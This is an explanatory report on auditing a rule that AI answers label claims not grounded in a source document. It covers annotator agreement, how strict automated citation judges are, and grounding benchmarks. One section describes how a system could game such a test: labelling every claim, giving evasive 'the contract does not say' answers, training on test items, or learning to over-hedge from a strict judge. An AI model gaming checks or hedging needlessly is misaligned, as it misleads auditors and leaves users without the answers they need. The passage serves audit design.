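Researchers often measure agreement between readers with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

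It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Readers can agree well when the task is narrow. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims that models supported with word-for-word quotes, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.85 on 70 cases. In *EverydayBench* (2026), two people compared 90 claims with the web pages cited for them and reached 0.81 on a version of kappa that penalises near misses less.

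Agreement was much worse in *SimInter* (2026), where three annotators judged 105 claims. When they only had to separate claims with no support from the rest, pairs of annotators agreed on 89% to 93% of claims, but kappa was between 0.11 and 0.37. Kappa was low partly because nearly all the claims had some support, which made chance agreement likely. For the pair that agreed on 93.3% of claims with a kappa of 0.20, chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. High raw agreement can therefore hide disagreement about which few claims are unsupported, and those are the claims that need labels.

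The *SimInter* annotators also disagreed about how much support is enough. In about a third of the comparisons, one annotator marked a claim as supported and the other as partly supported. The strictest annotator considered only a quarter of the claims fully supported.

This choice has a large effect on results. *Verifiable by Construction* found that most models' quotes at least partly supported the vast majority of their claims, but the share with full support ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. For a disclosure rule, partial support should not be enough. If a contract promises free replacement parts for two years and the system answers that repairs are free for two years, the buyer may get an unexpected bill for labour. It is better to split the answer into a claim about parts and a claim about labour than to argue about the whole sentence. The labour claim should then require a label.

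Splitting also helps with loose inferences. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) gives the example of an answer that said Taylor Swift became "less naive and more discerning" about relationships as she matured. The cited passage quotes someone who called her "way less naive". A human judge found no support, while GPT-4o found partial support. GPT-4o seems to have been right, because the passage supports "less naive" but not "more discerning".

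Human judges and GPT-4o gave the same grade, out of three, in only 56% of 6,742 comparisons. To study the disagreements, another person later reassessed 537 sentence-passage pairs. This person's agreement (kappa) was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original human judges. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a model can be a reliable alternative to human judges, but 0.27 is low, and the result may be better evidence of how carefully the original judges read than of how reliable the model is.

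Annotators still make mistakes after training. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators in two rounds to compare answers with source texts, some of them very long. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The researchers therefore collected up to six judgments for each sentence.

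An auditor could also require readers to show their evidence. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators selected up to three source sentences that bore most strongly on a claim, and could tick "I'm Uncertain" if the claim was too hard to judge. A second reader can check three sentences in a few seconds, and the uncertainty option discourages guessing.

The readers should decide before they see any automated verdict. When Thakur and colleagues showed human judges GPT-4o's grade first, exact matches with it rose from 56% to 72%, although the two sets of judgments covered different topics. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers reconsidered cases where models disagreed with the labels in two datasets of news summaries. When both models contradicted the original label, the researchers sided with the models in 15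 of 21 cases on one dataset and 55 of 63 on the other. The original labels may well have been wrong, but the researchers had also read the models' explanations, so the study can't show whether the models were correct or just persuasive.

Some claims will remain disputed, and the auditor can report how much they could change the results. Suppose readers cannot settle another 20 claims, none of which the system labelled. If all 20 are outside claims, recall falls from 75% to 68%. If all 20 are supported, recall stays at 75% and the false-alarm rate falls to 9%. A range this narrow would be acceptable, but 200 disputed claims would make it too wide for the test to show much.

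### Automated judges

Paying several people to read every claim is expensive, so most tests use software. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated judges on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled.

| Judge | Supported claims it accepted (%) | Unsupported claims it caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90 | 54 |
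| OpenScholar's judge | 50 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 92 |
| Ragas | 30 | 96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25 | 97 |

Goo and colleagues then gave the judges the same set of answers from research assistants. The share of citations flagged as unsupported varied by judge from about 3% to about 18%, mostly because the strict judges rejected citations that were fine. (The rates in the table evidently don't carry over to other material, since DeBERTa-NLI rejected three quarters of the supported claims there, but no judge flagged more than about 18% of these citations.) The judges also flagged different citations. Among the three that give a numerical score, when one flagged a citation, another also flagged it less than a third of the time on average.

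Newer models have a similar bias. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models on a long report in which they had altered many of the claims. For example, one altered claim said that a Taylor series is a finite sum, while the cited textbook said it is infinite. The models rejected 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of change, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the sources supported. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in how well the models judged factual support were within the margin of error.

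An audit of ordinary answers can greatly underestimate a system's recall if the auditor's software is too strict. For example, the software might catch two thirds of outside claims but wrongly reject a quarter of supported ones. Among 1,000 claims, 50 of which are outside claims, it would then count about 271 as outside claims, though most of these would be supported. The system with 75% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have labelled about 49 of those 271, so its recall would appear to be 18%.

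The auditor can avoid most of this problem by relying on planted facts, because software then only has to check whether the answer gives the deadline and whether a label appears beside it. Written guidance for each question also helps. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which tests models that listen to audio, found that question-specific guidance did more than any other change to bring an automated judge closer to human judgments. For the contracts, the guidance would list what each version establishes and what it leaves open.

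On short texts, some automated judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Verifiable by Construction*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the texts and reached kappas of 0.86 and 0.81 with the two annotators. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), however, the automated scorer failed a standard for agreement with either annotator, although the two annotators agreed with each other on 94 of 100 claims. In every remaining disagreement, the scorer was stricter than the people. Two models may therefore agree with each other just because they share this strictness.

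An imperfect judge can still reduce the amount of reading. Goo and colleagues take citations that people have found to be unsupported, sort them by the judge's score, and set a threshold:

*threshold = the k-th lowest score, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up*

Here n is the number of these citations and α is the share of unsupported citations the auditor is willing to miss. With 99 citations and α at 10%, k is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. People then read only the citations that score at or below it. The method does not limit how many supported citations they must read, and the guarantee fails if the new citations are harder to judge than the old ones. An auditor who moves from scientific articles to contracts would have to set the threshold again.

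### What grounding benchmarks measure

Google's FACTS Grounding is probably the best-known public test of grounded answers. It gives models documents of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as finance, medicine and law, and tells them to answer only from the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 74.2%, followed by GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. All three models are now at least a year old.

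An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, act as judges. On 320 answers that people had rated, GPT-5 was right 72% of the time and Gemini 76%. About 79% of those answers were grounded, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right more often than either model, but it would have caught none of the ungrounded ones. The published figures imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 grounded ones, while Gemini caught 33 and wrongly rejected 42.

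Changing the judges makes scores hard to compare over time. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark, the top score was 83.6%. Scores a year later were lower on the same prompts, but the judges were different, so the lower scores don't show that models had become worse.

FACTS also doesn't measure whether a model discloses its use of outside knowledge. A system that correctly told the company that the contract has no deadline, and then added New York's four-year deadline, labeled as outside knowledge and with a source, would probably fail for going outside the document. A high score shows only that a model can stay within a document when told to, which matters when a user asks for a documents-only answer.

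### Long documents

A checker can confirm that a contract contains a deadline by finding one sentence, but has to read the whole contract to confirm that it contains none. Chen and colleagues used source texts of up to 94,000 characters and found that every automated detector whose results they compared by text length did worse on texts of more than 5,000 characters. The F1 score of a general-purpose model acting as a judge fell from 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62, and that of a model they had trained for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

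The auditor can build a long document with known contents by adding schedules, specifications and correspondence to a short contract, then searching the result for other mentions of a deadline. The same four-year clause can then appear on page 2 of one version and page 180 of another. If false alarms rise with length, the system is probably failing to find clauses that are in the document.

If a RAG system's search doesn't pass page 180 to the model, "four years" needs a label under the draft rule, so the auditor can't score this case without the log. A company that refuses to share the log could still let the auditor test the system on documents short enough to fit entirely in the model's input.

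### Passing the test without obeying the rule

A system can get perfect recall by labeling every claim. Its false-alarm rate would then be 100%, and with outside claims at 5% of the total, only one label in twenty would be correct. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall corrects for this, because a system that labels everything, nothing or a random selection scores zero. The system in the example scores 75 − 10 = 65 points.

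A system can also obey the rule by never making an outside claim. But if it answers every question about the silent contract with "The contract does not say", the company doesn't get the deadline it wanted. Cheng and colleagues faced a similar problem with answers too vague to be wrong, such as one that said only that a company's revenue fell because it "faced challenges". FACTS counts such answers as failures. An auditor should report both how often a system gives the fact it is known to remember and how often it labels that fact.

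Developers may also train a system on the test itself. Cheng and colleagues keep some of their prompts private, and Vectara, which ranks models by how accurately they summarise documents, doesn't publish its articles. An auditor can go further and write new contracts for every test, since changing a deadline or a name takes little work.

At least some of the new documents should look real. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on a dataset of errors that a model had produced on request, and it scored 0.996 on that dataset. The same kind of detector scored 0.66 to 0.67 on datasets of errors that models had made unprompted. A developer could similarly train a system to label perfectly whenever a contract contains a suspicious 17-day limit. The auditor should therefore use plausible numbers, mix in real contracts with their owners' consent, and let the system make its own mistakes instead of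 planting errors in its answers.

Training against the auditor's software would cause a different problem. Leung and colleagues warn that a judge that rejects well-supported claims can teach a model to hedge too much. Here, the software would reward the system for putting labels on claims that the contract plainly states, so the system would learn to do so.

### Results that would show the rule to be unworkable

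One system's failure shows only that its developer has more work to do. Evidence against the rule itself would have to come from systems that developers had seriously tried to make compliant. The auditor should set the standards before seeing the results.

The rule would fail as a general standard if trained readers, working separately and citing their evidence, could not agree on which claims lack support. An auditor could then enforce it only for claims that are easy to compare with a text, such as dates, amounts and names. The rule would still cover the company's deadline, but not advice about whether a clause is unusual.

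The rule would also fail if no system could label most outside claims without also labelling many supported ones. The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common outside claims are. If they make up 5% of claims and the best systems can't get their false-alarm rate much below 10%, users would be right to ignore the labels. If a system's recall is good on short contracts but drops to its false-alarm rate on long ones, it no longer distinguishes outside claims from supported ones in the long contracts, where people need the most help.

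For the last test, the auditor could give some users answers with labels and others the same answers without them, include a few wrong outside claims, and count how many each group catches. Suppose users without labels catch 10% of the wrong claims. Users with labels catch 40% of the wrong claims that are labelled, but only 4% of the rest, because they trust unlabelled claims more. With 75% recall, they catch 31% in total. With 20% recall, they catch 11%, barely more than users without labels. If they trusted unlabelled claims a little more, they would catch fewer than users without labels.
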